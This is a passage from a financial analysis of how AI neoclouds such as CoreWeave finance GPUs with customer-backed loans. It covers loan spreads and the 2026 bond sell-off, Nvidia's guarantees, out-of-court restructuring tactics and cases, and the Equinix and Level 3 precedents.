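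Who can lend depends on the loan's credit rating. Life insurers have a lot of money to invest for long periods, but they must put most of it into investment-grade debt. CoreWeave's co-founder Brannin McBee told the Financial Times that the insurance industry's supply of capital "is unlimited" (Edwards, 2026, *CoreWeave investor explains how the loss-making AI ‘neocloud’ provider...*). Blackstone's credit and insurance arm was the lead investor in DDTL 4.0.

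A rating based on the customer depends on the customer's contract staying in force. The rating agency therefore has to judge how likely Meta is to pay, on which it has plenty of evidence, and how likely CoreWeave is to keep a large data centre running for six years, on which it has very little. Under its agreement with CoreWeave, OpenAI can end an order and recover any unused prepayment if an event outside either side's control, such as a natural disaster, has delayed delivery for 30 days. Meta's agreement also refunds prepayments after a long enough delay. Cape Fear contrasts these agreements with a GPU lease under which SpaceX reportedly has to pay rent even if the equipment fails. A loan backed by such a promise would be much closer to a loan to the customer.

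### Prices from 2023 to 2026

CoreWeave's first chip-backed loan cost a reported 11% to 14% a year. Its lenders, led by Blackstone and Magnetar, had no earlier deal to copy. The benchmark rate, SOFR, was then about 5.3%, so the spread over it was roughly 6 to 9 percentage points. The table combines Data Gravity's list with market reports to show how spreads moved after that.

| Date | Loan | Amount | Spread over SOFR | Customers behind it |
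|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | CoreWeave DDTL 1.0 | $2.3 billion | about 6 to 9 points | At least one investment-grade company |
| July 2025 | CoreWeave DDTL 3.0 | $2.6 billion | 4 points | OpenAI |
| March 2026 | CoreWeave DDTL 4.0 | $8.5 billion | 2.25 points | Meta |
| May 2026 | CoreWeave DDTL 5.0 | $3.1 billion | 4.5 points | Two below investment grade |
| August 2026 | CoreWeave DDTL 5.5 | $2.6 billion | 5.5 points | Contracts of about three years |
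| August 2026 | Lambda | $926 million | 3 points | One investment-grade company |
| December 2026 | CoreWeave DDTL 4.5 | $4.35 billion | 3 points | Meta |

The 2.25-point spread applies only to part of DDTL 4.0, since lenders provided $4.04 billion of it at a fixed rate of about 5.9%. Even so, that spread is roughly double the usual spread on corporate debt with a similar rating. Far fewer than 1% of A3-rated companies have historically defaulted in a given year, so lenders were presumably charging extra because this kind of loan was unfamiliar.

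Lambda, a smaller neocloud, borrowed in the same way. According to BCR's *Lambda closes US$926m GPU-backed term loan B at SOFR plus 300bp*, Moody's rated the loan Baa2, and Lambda will repay all of it by 31 December 2030 on a schedule matched to its customer's payments. The lenders have a claim on the servers and on the income the servers earn. They paid 99.5 cents for each dollar of the loan, which raises their return slightly. Nebius had borrowed $775 million in July at 2.5 points over SOFR, half a point less than Lambda.

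Data Gravity reports that lenders still quote small neoclouds without a highly rated customer 8 to 9 percentage points over SOFR, about what CoreWeave paid in 2023.

Data Gravity treats CoreWeave's loans as a natural experiment. DDTL 5.5 costs 3.25 points more than DDTL 4.0 for broadly the same hardware and the same operator, a difference the paper attributes to the customers and their contracts. The loans were made five months apart, and changes in the market may explain part of the gap. But CoreWeave, the parent company, guarantees DDTL 5.5 in full and DDTL 4.0 hardly at all, which should have made DDTL 5.5 cheaper. Lenders evidently valued the Meta contract behind DDTL 4.0 far more than CoreWeave's guarantee.

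### The sell-off of October 2026

Investors had been relaxed about CoreWeave a few months earlier. In June, Applied Digital, a developer building a data centre for CoreWeave in North Dakota, sold $1.59 billion of junk bonds at a yield of 7%. Investors had wanted 10% for the same project six months before (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). CoreWeave itself sold unsecured notes in June at 9.675%.

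On 7 October, worries about the economy and the scale of AI spending set off a worldwide fall in AI-related securities. Burns (2026), in *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks*, describes the events that followed. An Australian neocloud, Firmus Technologies, shelved its stock-market listing within three days of starting to market it. On 14 October CoreWeave's shares fell 15% after the investor Chamath Palihapitiya posted a chart of its bond yields and asked whether AI construction was creating a private credit bubble. DiMauro (2026), in *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes*, reported that investors were buying credit default swaps on Oracle as well as CoreWeave. On 19 October Microsoft cancelled a data-centre deal in Britain. The next day shares in Elice, a South Korean cloud company, fell 32% on their first day of trading.

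CoreWeave's unsecured notes due in 2031 fell to 79.25 cents on the dollar, a yield of almost 16%, and those due in 2032 fell to 77.5 cents. With benchmark rates around 4%, a 16% yield is a spread of about 12 percentage points, which closely matched the price of the swaps.

Prices of the chip-backed loans hardly moved. On 22 October dealers quoted DDTL 5.5 at 97.75 to 98.75 cents on the dollar, DDTL 5.0 at 99 to 99.5, and DDTL 4.0 at 98.5 to 99.5. An investor with $100 million of the 2032 notes had lost more than $20 million, compared with about $1 million on the same amount of DDTL 4.0.

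Part of this price gap exists because a loan that repays some principal every month returns money sooner than a bond that repays everything in 2032. The same rise in the return investors demand therefore cuts the loan's price by less. The yields were still far apart at those prices, at about 10% on DDTL 5.5 and almost 16% on the notes.

The formula gives a rough idea of the losses loan investors expected. The swaps implied that CoreWeave had a 20% chance of default each year, assuming 40% recovery. If every chip-backed loan would default with it, holders of DDTL 5.0, which still traded near full price with a spread of 4.5 points, must have expected to lose no more than about 4.5 / 20, or 23%, in a default. For DDTL 4.0 the figure is about 11%. Alternatively, investors may have expected payments on the loans to continue while the parent company was in bankruptcy. Either way, they expected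 the contracts and the subsidiaries to survive a CoreWeave default.

The notes fell further in November. The 2031 notes yielded 17.9% on 25 November, by Cape Fear's figures, and the 2032 notes fell to 71.75 cents on the dollar before recovering to 79.25 on 3 December. That same week, CoreWeave sold DDTL 4.5 to finance chips for Meta. The banks first suggested a spread of 3.25 points, for a yield of at least 7.6%, according to 金融界's *CoreWeave以Meta GPU租约抵押寻求43亿美元贷款 收益率7.6%* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Investors ordered more than $10 billion, and the banks cut the spread to 3 points and sold the loan at 98.75 cents, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026).

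DDTL 4.0 and DDTL 4.5 have the same operator and customer, so comparing them shows the effect of the sell-off better than most comparisons do. The spread rose by 0.75 points between March and December, which adds about $33 million a year in interest on $4.35 billion. Over roughly the same period, the yield on CoreWeave's unsecured notes rose by about 6 points. Meta's own five-year notes paid 5.85%, so investors in DDTL 4.5 accepted only about 1.5 points more for relying on CoreWeave to run the machines.

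### Two readings of the prices

Sceptics think the notes are the better guide. George Schultze, who runs a fund that invests in distressed companies, told Burns that CoreWeave was "Exhibit One" for companies with too much debt, and that it might run out of ways to borrow and have to sell shares. The research firm Gartner estimates that 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030, because their revenues won't cover their spending.

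Data Gravity argues that customers, lenders, insurers and Nvidia each bear a separate part of the risk of chip-backed loans, but all of them lose if demand for AI stops growing. It says the loans look safe because nobody has yet had to sell the collateral. The broadest public record of used-GPU sales covers 10,911 units sold over three years for $26.3 million in total, whereas CoreWeave alone owes $17.6 billion on chip-backed loans. Data Gravity searched the DDTL 5.5 agreement for terms such as "appraisal", "orderly liquidation" and "remarketing" and found none, so the agreement gives lenders no set procedure for finding out what the chips would sell for.

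The asset manager Carlyle thinks private lenders could finance about $1 trillion of AI infrastructure, and advises them to limit their exposure to the sector before it grows further. Such a limit caps a lender's losses if its AI loans all fail together, which a high spread on each loan does not.

Evan Schlossman, whose investment company Neostellar Capital has owned CoreWeave shares since 2024, told Edwards that the critics were wrong and described CoreWeave's customers as extremely creditworthy. Their contracts are noncancellable. At the end of June they had committed to buy $103.7 billion of services, with 41% of it, about $42.5 billion, due by the end of 2028. CoreWeave then had $35.6 billion of debt. Goldman Sachs analysts argued that the market was overestimating CoreWeave's future borrowing costs and underestimating what its equipment would earn. Luke Yang, who covers the shares for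 Morningstar, said the company could issue shares or convertible notes now that ordinary debt had become expensive. It had sold $4.2 billion of convertibles at 2.875% in September.

Schlossman's comparison makes the company's finances look better than they are, because the $42.5 billion also has to pay for electricity, rent, staff and interest, and the debt kept growing after June. The contracts may also be less firm than he suggests. Cape Fear found that in the third quarter CoreWeave moved $1.9 billion of customers' prepayments out of deferred revenue "as contracts became cancellable". CoreWeave has disclosed no refunds in its filings and says it is complying with its loan terms.

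Lenders have already marked down some secured loans because of delivery problems. In September 2026 Oracle, the tenant of an unfinished data-centre campus in New Mexico, sent the developer a notice seeking to defer payments if the campus missed its 2028 date. Oracle said such notices do not by themselves establish a delay. According to Cape Fear, the Financial Times reported that the campus's $18 billion of loans were priced at only 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. Those loans fell much further than CoreWeave's chip-backed loans, even though Oracle is a far larger company. James Martin, a credit strategist at the bank SMBC, told Reuters that investors were still willing to finance projects further from completion but wanted more compensation.

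The two readings mostly concern different debts, so both could prove right. CoreWeave's parent company could fail and wipe out much of the notes' value while Meta kept paying for its chips. The sceptics' case against the loans depends on what happens when contracts end, and those signed in 2023 and 2024 begin to expire in 2027. If customers renew them at good prices, lenders will have evidence for the bet they made in DDTL 5.5. If they don't, the loans that outlast their contracts will weaken first, and lenders will probably stop making loans of that kind.

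### Guarantees from Nvidia and others

A borrower without a creditworthy enough customer can look for a creditworthy guarantor. Guarantees in AI computing are mainly of two kinds, which protect lenders from different events.

Under a capacity guarantee, the guarantor promises to buy computing that the neocloud can't sell. Suppose the small neocloud's customer leaves after three years, when $45.8 million of the loan is outstanding. The company needs $36.4 million a year to cover its loan payment and running costs, and the best new customer offers $30 million for the whole cluster. A guarantor that had promised to pay $36.4 million a year would keep the loan on schedule for its last two years. But the neocloud must still be able to run the machines, so the guarantee is worth little if the neocloud collapses.

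Under a residual value guarantee, the guarantor promises that the equipment or building will be worth at least a set amount on a certain date, and pays the difference if it isn't. In the hardware example, the lender is owed $28 on the $70 loan after three years, and a forced sale raises $18. If a guarantor had promised a value of $27, it would pay $9 and the lender would lose only $1. The guarantor would owe the $9 even if the operator had shut down.

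With a guarantee, the lender loses money only if the borrower defaults and the guarantor also fails to pay. Without one, the lender needed a spread of 3.5 points on the $70 loan in its third year, at a 10% chance of default. If a guarantor failed to pay in one default out of ten, the lender would need a spread of 0.35 points.

Nvidia has become the main guarantor. It has agreed to buy up to $6.3 billion of CoreWeave's unsold capacity through 2032. In August 2026 it signed preliminary agreements for financing programmes with six large investment firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and Blackstone. The programmes aim to reach $500 billion, and Nvidia kept an option to guarantee $125 billion of that. It also filed a residual value guarantee of up to $105 billion on data centres that SB Energy is building for OpenAI.

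Data Gravity reports that the $105 billion guarantee covers the cost of buildings, power and transmission lines but excludes Nvidia's own equipment, so lenders cannot use it to recover losses on chips. Data Gravity infers that Nvidia, the company with the best information about GPU prices, won't promise what its chips will be worth. A simpler explanation may be that the document classes the equipment as the guarantor's property, and Nvidia would not need to guarantee to others the value of something it could take back.

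Other large companies have guaranteed buildings instead of chips. Google backed $1.8 billion of the rent that Fluidstack, a neocloud, owes to the bitcoin miner TeraWulf, in return for rights to buy about 8% of TeraWulf. Meta has given residual value guarantees on a Louisiana data-centre venture of which it owns 20%. The guarantees have a threshold of about $28 billion that declines over time, according to Meta's quarterly report, as summarised in EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026).

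Data Gravity objects that if demand for AI fell, neoclouds would default and Nvidia's guarantees would come due just as its chip sales dropped. That is a good reason to value a guarantee from Nvidia below one from an equally rich company in another industry, but Nvidia's guarantee still has value because its balance sheet is far stronger than any neocloud's. Lenders have most reason to worry about the total size of the guarantees, which outsiders can't easily judge while much of the total consists of options and preliminary agreements.

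Zankore, a new company backed by Nvidia, Nokia and the telecom group Ooredoo, borrowed on much better terms than small neoclouds usually get. It plans to rent GPUs in Indonesia, mainly to American financial-technology companies. *Nvidia-backed Zankore raises a $3.1bn loan to buy Nvidia GPUs for Indonesia* (Dina, 2026) reported in September that the lenders were Citi, ING, Natixis, QNB and UOB, and the spread was 3.3 points over SOFR. Small neoclouds without a strong customer have been quoting 8 to 9 points, so the backing appeared to save Zankore about $150 million a year or more. Most of that saving probably came from Nvidia, which was to buy up to 100 megawatts of unsold capacity for six years.

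The five banks intended to sell most of the loan to other lenders by the end of October but had not done so by early December, according to Faisal's *Banks Balk at $3.1 Billion Nvidia-Backed AI Chip Loan as Syndication Stalls* (2026), which recounts a story first reported by Bloomberg. Both that article and Hindustan Times' *$3.1 billion AI chip loan backed by Nvidia stalls amid scrutiny* (2026) report that Nvidia and the lenders had not settled the final terms of the guarantee. Zankore had not approved the financial forecast that other lenders' credit committees needed to see. Since 19 November, shipping advanced chips to Indonesia has required a US export licence. S&P had warned that it might cut Nvidia's AA rating because of concerns about its management and governance, and a downgrade would make any guarantee from Nvidia worth less.

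Nobody has defaulted on the Zankore loan or cancelled it, and the obstacles could all be removed. For now, the five banks have committed an average of $620 million each to a company with no track record, relying on a guarantee that Nvidia has not signed. Even if signed, the guarantee would cover only half of the 200 megawatts that Zankore plans to have running by mid-2027.

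## Restructuring outside court

A company that cannot meet its debts usually tries to renegotiate them privately before it files for Chapter 11. In bankruptcy, a neocloud pays legal fees, its lenders can stop funding partly drawn loans, its customers may place their next orders elsewhere, and its GPUs lose value while creditors argue. Managers and shareholders also want to avoid a filing because a bankruptcy plan can cancel the shares and replace the managers. Creditors often agree to a private deal, since anyone who expects 45 cents on the dollar after a long case should prefer 60 cents now.

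Gilson, John and Lang (1990) studied 169 American companies that were in distress between 1978 and 1987. About half restructured their debt privately, and the rest filed for bankruptcy. The companies that avoided filing tended to have fewer kinds of lender and to owe a larger share of their debt to banks. CoreWeave does not fit that description well, because it has several bond issues, seven chip-backed loans and billions of dollars of vendor financing.

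### Selling shares, convertibles and warrants

Selling shares is the simplest remedy because no creditor has to agree to it. Suppose a neocloud is worth $1.2 billion, owes $1 billion on unsecured notes and has no other debt. Its 20 million shares are then worth $10 each. It can raise $100 million by selling 10 million new shares at $10, and the old shareholders lose nothing. If buyers will pay only $5, it has to sell 20 million. The old shareholders then own half of the $300 million of equity, so their holding falls from $200 million to $150 million. The noteholders gain either way, because $300 million of value now ranks below them instead of $200 million.

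Selling new shares stops working if the business is worth only $650 million and owes noteholders $1 billion. Another $100 million of cash would raise the value backing the notes from 65 to 75 cents on the dollar, but the new shares would be worthless unless the business later recovered. Economists call this problem debt overhang, so a company should sell shares before it badly needs the cash.

Convertible notes are easier to sell than shares, because buyers are still creditors if the company fails. Other noteholders bear some of the risk, because the convertibles usually rank equally with their notes and share in the same recovery. Convertibles dilute shareholders only if the share price rises far enough for holders to convert, and companies can buy options to limit that dilution. According to Cape Fear Advisors, CoreWeave spent $566.2 million in September 2026 on options that offset dilution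 while its shares are between $97.85 and $199.70. That was more than an eighth of the $4.2 billion it raised from convertibles that month.

A company can also issue warrants, often to lenders in return for waiving a breach. This uses no cash, but shareholders give up part of any recovery.

### Buying back and exchanging bonds

If a company's bonds trade well below face value, it can buy them back and cancel the debt for less than it owes. At the November low of 71.75 cents on the dollar, $100 million would have retired about $139 million of CoreWeave's 2032 notes. Bondholders who sell lock in a loss, and shareholders gain if the company survives.

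When a company buys back some of its notes, the remaining noteholders gain only if it pays less than the notes would otherwise recover. Suppose the $650 million neocloud has $100 million of its value in cash. If it spends the cash on notes at 50 cents on the dollar, it retires $200 million of them, and the remaining $550 million covers 69% of the $800 million still outstanding, up from 65%. If it pays 80 cents, it retires only $125 million, and coverage falls to 63%. Secured lenders often restrict such purchases because the cash leaves the company before they have been repaid. American tax law treats cancelled debt as income, with exceptions for insolvent companies and those in Chapter 11.

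Exchanging bonds for shares uses no cash. If the noteholders swap all their notes for 90% of the shares, their stake in the debt-free company is worth $585 million, or 58.5 cents on the dollar. The old shareholders keep 10%, worth $65 million, although under strict priority they would get nothing. Noteholders may accept this split if a bankruptcy would cut the company's value to $450 million.

An exchange for new debt leaves the shareholders in control. The company might offer $60 of new notes for each $100 of old ones, cutting its debt to $600 million and leaving $50 million of value for the shareholders. Noteholders recover slightly more than they would by taking shares, but they don't benefit from any later rise in the company's value.

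### Taking over the collateral

A secured lender can sometimes act without anyone else's agreement. Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the state law on loans secured by movable and financial property, lets a lender seize its collateral after a default without a court order, as long as it does not breach the peace. The lender can then sell the collateral after notifying the borrower, any guarantors and other registered lenders. Ten days' notice is normally enough between businesses, and every aspect of the sale must be commercially reasonable. The buyer takes the property free of the lender's lien and any lower-ranking liens. If the sale does not cover the debt, the lender keeps an unsecured claim for the rest. Any surplus goes to lower-ranking lenders and then to the borrower.

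The lender may bid the debt it is owed at a public auction of the collateral. It usually cannot buy the collateral in a private sale unless that type of property trades on a recognised market, and used GPUs do not yet have one. After defaulting, a borrower can also agree to let the lender keep the collateral in settlement of the loan.

A chip lender's best collateral may be the shares of the subsidiary that owns the GPUs, because whoever takes the shares also gets the subsidiary's customer contract and bank accounts. A year into the small neocloud's loan, taking the shares would give the lender a working cluster worth about $95 million in place of the $83.6 million it was owed. The parent, and therefore its noteholders, would lose the $11.4 million difference unless a rival bidder paid for it.

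When lenders foreclose on a subsidiary's shares, the subsidiary still owes its suppliers, and its customer may have a right to leave because ownership has changed. A parent that dislikes the price can stop the sale by filing for Chapter 11 first.

### Why bondholders refuse good offers

The neocloud in the earlier example owes $1 billion and offers $60 of new notes for each $100 of old ones. It is worth $650 million if the exchange succeeds and $450 million if it files for bankruptcy. If all noteholders accept, each gets 60 cents on the dollar, compared with 45 cents in bankruptcy. The table shows what a small noteholder recovers, in cents per dollar of the original claim, if the old and new notes rank equally.

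| What the other noteholders do | Holder who accepts | Holder who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all accept, and the company survives | 60 | 100 |
| Holders of 30% refuse, and the company files | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| Nearly all refuse, and the company files | 27 | 45 |

Refusing the exchange pays a noteholder more in every row. When nearly everyone else accepts, the company's debt falls enough that it can pay the holdout in full. When the exchange fails, a holder who accepted has already cut its claim to 60 and must share the remaining value with holders still claiming 100. Noteholders who each act sensibly can therefore cause a bankruptcy that leaves all of them worse off.

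Companies usually respond by making the offer conditional on acceptance by holders of perhaps 95% of the notes. They may also give the new notes a lien, so that holders who refuse risk recovering less. In the second row, holders of the new notes would then receive their full 60 cents, leaving $30 million for $300 million of old notes, or 10 cents on the dollar. A company can grant the lien only if the terms of its existing debts allow more secured borrowing.

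### The right of each bondholder to be paid

Letting a majority of bondholders bind the rest would solve the holdout problem, but American law prevents this for publicly sold bonds. Section 316(b) of the Trust Indenture Act of 1939 provides that a bondholder's right to receive principal and interest "shall not be impaired or affected without the consent of such holder", as quoted in Dechert's *Second Circuit Issues Reversal in Closely Watched Marblegate Case* (2017). Companies sell many junk bonds privately, outside the Act, but the bond contracts usually give holders similar protection.

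The leading case on the limits of that protection involved Education Management, an operator of for-profit colleges with $1.3 billion of secured debt and $217 million of unsecured notes, according to Kramer Levin's *A Look at the Second Circuit Decision in Marblegate*. It could not use Chapter 11, because colleges that file lose access to federal student aid. In 2014 it offered noteholders shares in exchange for their notes, which would cut the value of their claims by an estimated 67%. If any noteholder refused, the secured lenders would release the parent's guarantee of the notes, foreclose on the assets under Article 9 and sell them to a new subsidiary of the same parent. The new subsidiary would issue debt and shares only to creditors who had agreed. Those who refused would keep their notes, but the company that owed the money would have no assets.

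Marblegate, a fund with about $14 million of the notes, sued. The trial court ordered Education Management to keep guaranteeing Marblegate's notes and pay them in full. In January 2017 the federal appeals court in New York reversed that decision by two votes to one. According to Justia's summary of *Marblegate Asset Management v. Education Management Finance Corp* (2017), section 316(b) prohibits only changing a bond's core payment terms without the holder's consent. The amount, interest rate and due date on Marblegate's notes had not changed, so its practical inability to collect did not violate the section.

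The law firm Chapman points out that a holdout in that position can still sue under state law, for example by arguing that the transfer was meant to cheat creditors or that the new company is just a continuation of the old one. Those claims are slower and less certain than an order to pay. For a neocloud's noteholders, the ruling means that secured lenders with a lien on the whole business can help the company move its assets to a new company that doesn't owe them anything. The threat is strongest where the lien is broadest, since lenders can foreclose only on assets the lien covers.

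### The prepackaged bankruptcy

A company can bind holdouts through a very short Chapter 11 case. In a prepackaged bankruptcy, the company sends creditors its plan and collects their votes before it files. Once a class has accepted by the usual majorities, the court can impose the plan on its other members. The Trust Indenture Act doesn't prevent this, because bankruptcy law overrides it.

In the example, holders of $700 million of notes might vote for the deal and holders of $300 million against it. The private exchange would fail, but a prepackaged plan would give all of them 60 cents on the dollar. The court case takes only a month or two, sometimes less, and the company often keeps paying suppliers and staff as usual. If the case cost $20 million, the company would still be worth $630 million, enough to support its $600 million of new notes. The prospect of such a case may also persuade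 holdouts to accept the exchange.

A company that goes through bankruptcy quickly and changes only its debts may come out with the same unprofitable business. The fabric retailer Joann finished a brief prepackaged case in 2024, filed again less than nine months later and sold its assets to a liquidator, according to Choate's *The Insolvency Insider* (2026). A neocloud with too many data-centre leases would have the same problem, because it needs time in court to find out which customers will stay before it rejects any leases.

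### Exchanges that favour some lenders

Loan agreements usually let lenders who hold a majority of the debt change most terms. In an uptier exchange, a company offers that majority new debt that ranks ahead of the old loan. The majority approves the changes that make this possible, and the other lenders move down the order of payment. The company gets new money or less debt, so it has an interest in setting its lenders against one another.

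Serta Simmons Bedding, a mattress maker, restructured its debt outside court in June 2020. Lenders holding 52.6% of its $1.887 billion first-lien loan exchanged $992 million of it for $734 million of new debt and lent the company another $200 million, according to Mayer Brown's *Serta Simmons Bedding* (2026). The $200 million ranked first for repayment, the $734 million second, and the other lenders' $895 million behind both. Serta did not offer those other lenders a chance to take part.

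The loan agreement required lenders to share payments in proportion to their loans, and no majority could remove that requirement. The agreement made an exception for loans that Serta bought in the "open market". A bankruptcy judge accepted in 2023 that the private exchange qualified. On 31 December 2024 the federal appeals court that covers Texas reversed that ruling, holding that an open market must be generally open to different buyers and sellers. The court also overturned a promise in Serta's bankruptcy plan to cover the favoured lenders' liability.

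The case returned to the bankruptcy court in Texas, which ruled on 7 July 2026 that the favoured lenders owed damages. They argued that "payment" meant cash, but the judge, Christopher Lopez, pointed out that the clause also covered set-off, which involves no cash. Lopez then worked out what the excluded lenders would have had if the others had shared:

- Their proportionate share of the new debt was 895 / 1,887 × $734 million, or $348 million, which they should have received in cash.
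- They would have kept $547 million of old loans, worth about $137 million at the market price of 25 cents.
- They actually kept $895 million of old loans, worth $224 million.

The difference is $261 million. Interest at 9% a year for just over six years adds about $142 million, which is why Jones Day's *Houston Bankruptcy Court Holds Participating Lenders Liable for Approximately $400 Million* (2026) uses the higher total. Serta owes none of it because its bankruptcy plan had cancelled claims against the company.

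The excluded lenders had proposed a deal of their own, in which Serta would have moved assets out of the other lenders' reach and borrowed against them. They had also offered $30 million to stop the uptier. Lopez held that neither act defeated a claim for breach of contract, because Serta had invited lenders to compete.

Other courts have allowed similar deals where the contracts were looser. A New York appeals court dismissed a challenge to an uptier by Mitel Networks, ruling that none of the changes needed further consent, according to Jones Day (2025). In March 2022 Wesco Aircraft, a parts distributor, needed two-thirds of its noteholders to release their collateral but had the support of only about 59%. It issued new notes to its supporters, which raised their share above two-thirds, and they voted to release the liens. A bankruptcy judge ruled for the excluded holders, but a district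 court reversed the ruling on 8 December 2025. Cadwalader's *Not All Things Are Sacred* explains that Judge Randy Crane found the contracts required only a majority for the new notes and two-thirds for the release. The excluded holders have appealed, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

Uptiers remained common after the first Serta ruling. The research service Covenant Review tracked 47 deals of this general kind in 2025, and 37 included an uptier, according to JD Supra's *Distressed Debt Legal Insights*. The damages award may deter lenders more, because they now know they can owe hundreds of millions of dollars six years after a deal. But the award rests on the wording of one contract, and newer deals typically let excluded lenders join on worse terms. A fund buying one of CoreWeave's syndicated loans should check which changes require every lender's consent and whether the company can buy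 back the loan privately.

### Equinix in 2002

Two companies survived the telecom bust by restructuring early, while many of their competitors filed for bankruptcy. One was Equinix, which rents space in data centres where networks connect to one another. It borrowed $200 million in December 1999 through 13% bonds due in 2007 and sold shares to the public at $12 in August 2000. By the autumn of 2002 many of its customers had failed, its shares traded well below a dollar, and it risked breaching the terms of its bank loan.

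Equinix had already retired some of its bonds during the year. In October it announced a merger with two Asian data-centre businesses, Pihana Pacific and i-STT, which it paid for in shares. Singapore Technologies Telemedia, which owned i-STT, also invested $30 million in secured convertible notes. The deal depended on most of the remaining bondholders accepting shares and cash for their bonds. They did, and it closed on 31 December, leaving about $30 million of the original $200 million in bonds outstanding.

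Equinix recorded a gain of about $114 million on the debt it retired that year, which suggests bondholders received roughly a third of what they were owed, valued at the prices of the time. Old shareholders kept around 30% of the enlarged company before counting the Singapore group's convertibles. Equinix replaced every 32 old shares with one new one, so a buyer at the $12 listing price needed $384 a share to break even. The shares did not reach that price until 2016.

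Bondholders who kept their new shares recovered far more than a third, because the shares rose from a few dollars in early 2003 to about $28 by the end of that year. Those who had refused the exchange did well without the risk of holding shares, since Equinix kept paying them 13% interest and redeemed their bonds in 2004. They are the successful holdouts in the first row of the table.

Equinix could offer its bondholders a share in buildings that would be useful for decades, but a share in a neocloud whose main asset is five-year-old GPUs would be much less likely to recover its value.

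### Level 3 in 2002

Level 3 Communications, which had built a long-distance fibre network, had far more debt than Equinix but also more cash. In 2001 it paid about $731 million for bonds with a face value of $1.7 billion, or 43 cents on the dollar. This saved Level 3 nearly $1 billion of principal, which the sellers gave up because they preferred cash to waiting.

Level 3 still owed about $6 billion and warned that it might miss the minimum revenue its bank loan required in 2002. That year it bought two software resellers, whose sales helped it meet the requirement. In July it raised $500 million, with $300 million from the Longleaf Partners funds and $100 million each from Legg Mason and Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway. They bought ten-year notes that paid 9%, ranked behind Level 3's other debt and could be converted into shares at $3.41. Level 3's chairman, Walter Scott, was also a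 Berkshire director, which gave the company an unusually good connection to one of the few investors with money to spend.

Level 3's existing bondholders gave up nothing. The company raised $500 million of new money that ranked below their bonds, and it never defaulted on those bonds. The new investors could convert their notes into about 147 million shares, a little over a quarter of the enlarged company, and did so in 2003. The rescue diluted the old shareholders, although the share price jumped when the company announced it.

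Level 3's shareholders were not wiped out, but those who bought near the 2000 peak of about $130 a share did not get their money back. In 2016 CenturyLink agreed to buy the company for cash and stock worth $66.50 a share, equal to $4.43 for each share held before a 2011 reverse split that turned fifteen shares into one. Someone who bought at around $3, just before the 2002 rescue, made a small profit over fourteen years.

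### CoreWeave's financing of December 2026

CoreWeave's deal of 7 December 2026 resembles Level 3's more than Equinix's, because no existing creditor gave anything up. The company announced more than $9.5 billion of new money, which Cape Fear Advisors broke down by component.

| Source | Amount | What CoreWeave gave in return |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Street, a trading firm | $3 billion | Shares and warrants |
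| Buyers on the stock market | about $650 million | Ordinary shares |
| A new customer | more than $1.5 billion | Computing it has still to deliver |
| Lenders on DDTL 4.5 | up to $4.35 billion | A subsidiary's debt, repaid from Meta's contract |

Jane Street bought 50 million units at $60 each. Every unit included a warrant to buy a share at $95 until December 2031. In addition, 7 million of the units contained a share, and the other 43 million contained a pre-funded warrant, which is a right to a share that the buyer has already paid for. This split lets Jane Street stay below a 9.9% limit on its ownership.

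CoreWeave described the $60 price as a 25% premium to its last closing price of $47.94, but the $60 bought both a share and the $95 warrant. In option models, a warrant's value depends mainly on how much the share price is likely to move. Cape Fear's estimates for the warrant range from $18 to $32, which leaves $28 to $42 for the share. Bawa (2026), in *What Jane Street Paid for Its CoreWeave Stake*, used the prices of CoreWeave's traded options to value the warrant at about $24, which implies $36 for the share. A different assumption about long-dated options raises Bawa's estimate for the share to about $42. On all of these estimates, CoreWeave sold its shares for less than their closing price and less than the $109 Jane Street had paid in April.

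Bawa's main estimate is that Jane Street received shares worth $2.4 billion and warrants worth $1.2 billion for its $3 billion, so the deal cost existing shareholders about $600 million. Faisal (2026) reports in *Jane Street Pays a 25% Premium for $3 Billion of CoreWeave Stock* that the shares fell about 6% that day, a loss of about $1.5 billion. Investors may also have been reacting to CoreWeave's need for the money.

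The alternatives were not obviously better for shareholders. Raising $3 billion by selling ordinary shares would have taken about 63 million shares even at the full market price, compared with 50 million in the Jane Street deal. The warrants make the Jane Street deal more expensive only if the share price passes roughly $127. If Jane Street exercises all its warrants, CoreWeave will have issued 100 million shares for $7.75 billion, an average of $77.50. By Bawa's count, that would increase the number of Class A shares by 19.7%, so a 1% holding would fall to about 0.84%.

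The deal is weaker evidence that CoreWeave can raise equity easily because the buyer, Jane Street, is also a customer. Jane Street signed a $6 billion contract for CoreWeave's computing in April, so it would lose more than its investment if the company failed. Nvidia, which bought shares in January, also has a business interest in CoreWeave's survival. Cape Fear had argued in August that anyone buying a large block of new CoreWeave shares would probably need such an interest.

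CoreWeave's noteholders gain from the $3.65 billion of equity because it ranks below them and pays no interest. Raising the same amount from unsecured notes at 16% would have cost about $580 million a year in interest. If CoreWeave failed with all that cash still at the parent, it would add about 9 cents on the dollar to recoveries on the $40 billion of notes, guaranteed loans and vendor financing that could claim it.

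The $3.65 billion in cash is unlikely to stay at the parent. CoreWeave expects to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026 (Stanciuc 2026, *CoreWeave says it has funded its AI cloud contracts through 2027*), so the cash would cover about five weeks of spending. If the parent uses it for the part of GPU purchases that chip lenders do not finance, the money moves into subsidiaries where those lenders are paid first.

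The other two sources help noteholders less. DDTL 4.5 adds no claim on the parent, but its lenders take the cash from Meta's contract until the subsidiary has repaid them. The prepayment creates a claim that ranks alongside the notes until CoreWeave delivers the computing, and the customer may be able to get a refund if its contract becomes cancellable. Prepayments and deposits total more than $10.5 billion, including the $9 billion that CoreWeave had already announced, according to TMTPost's *CoreWeave称已落实2027年底前积压订单所需融资*. That is about half the value of the notes.

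CoreWeave says it now has enough parent-level funding to deliver its existing contracts through 2027, and that any further funding it raises that year would mainly support growth. If that is correct, the risk of default before 2028 has fallen. But $14.6 billion of its debt comes due in 2031 and 2032. Jane Street's warrants could bring in $4.75 billion by December 2031, but only if the shares are above $95. In that case, CoreWeave could probably refinance its notes anyway.

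## The telecom defaults of 2001 to 2004

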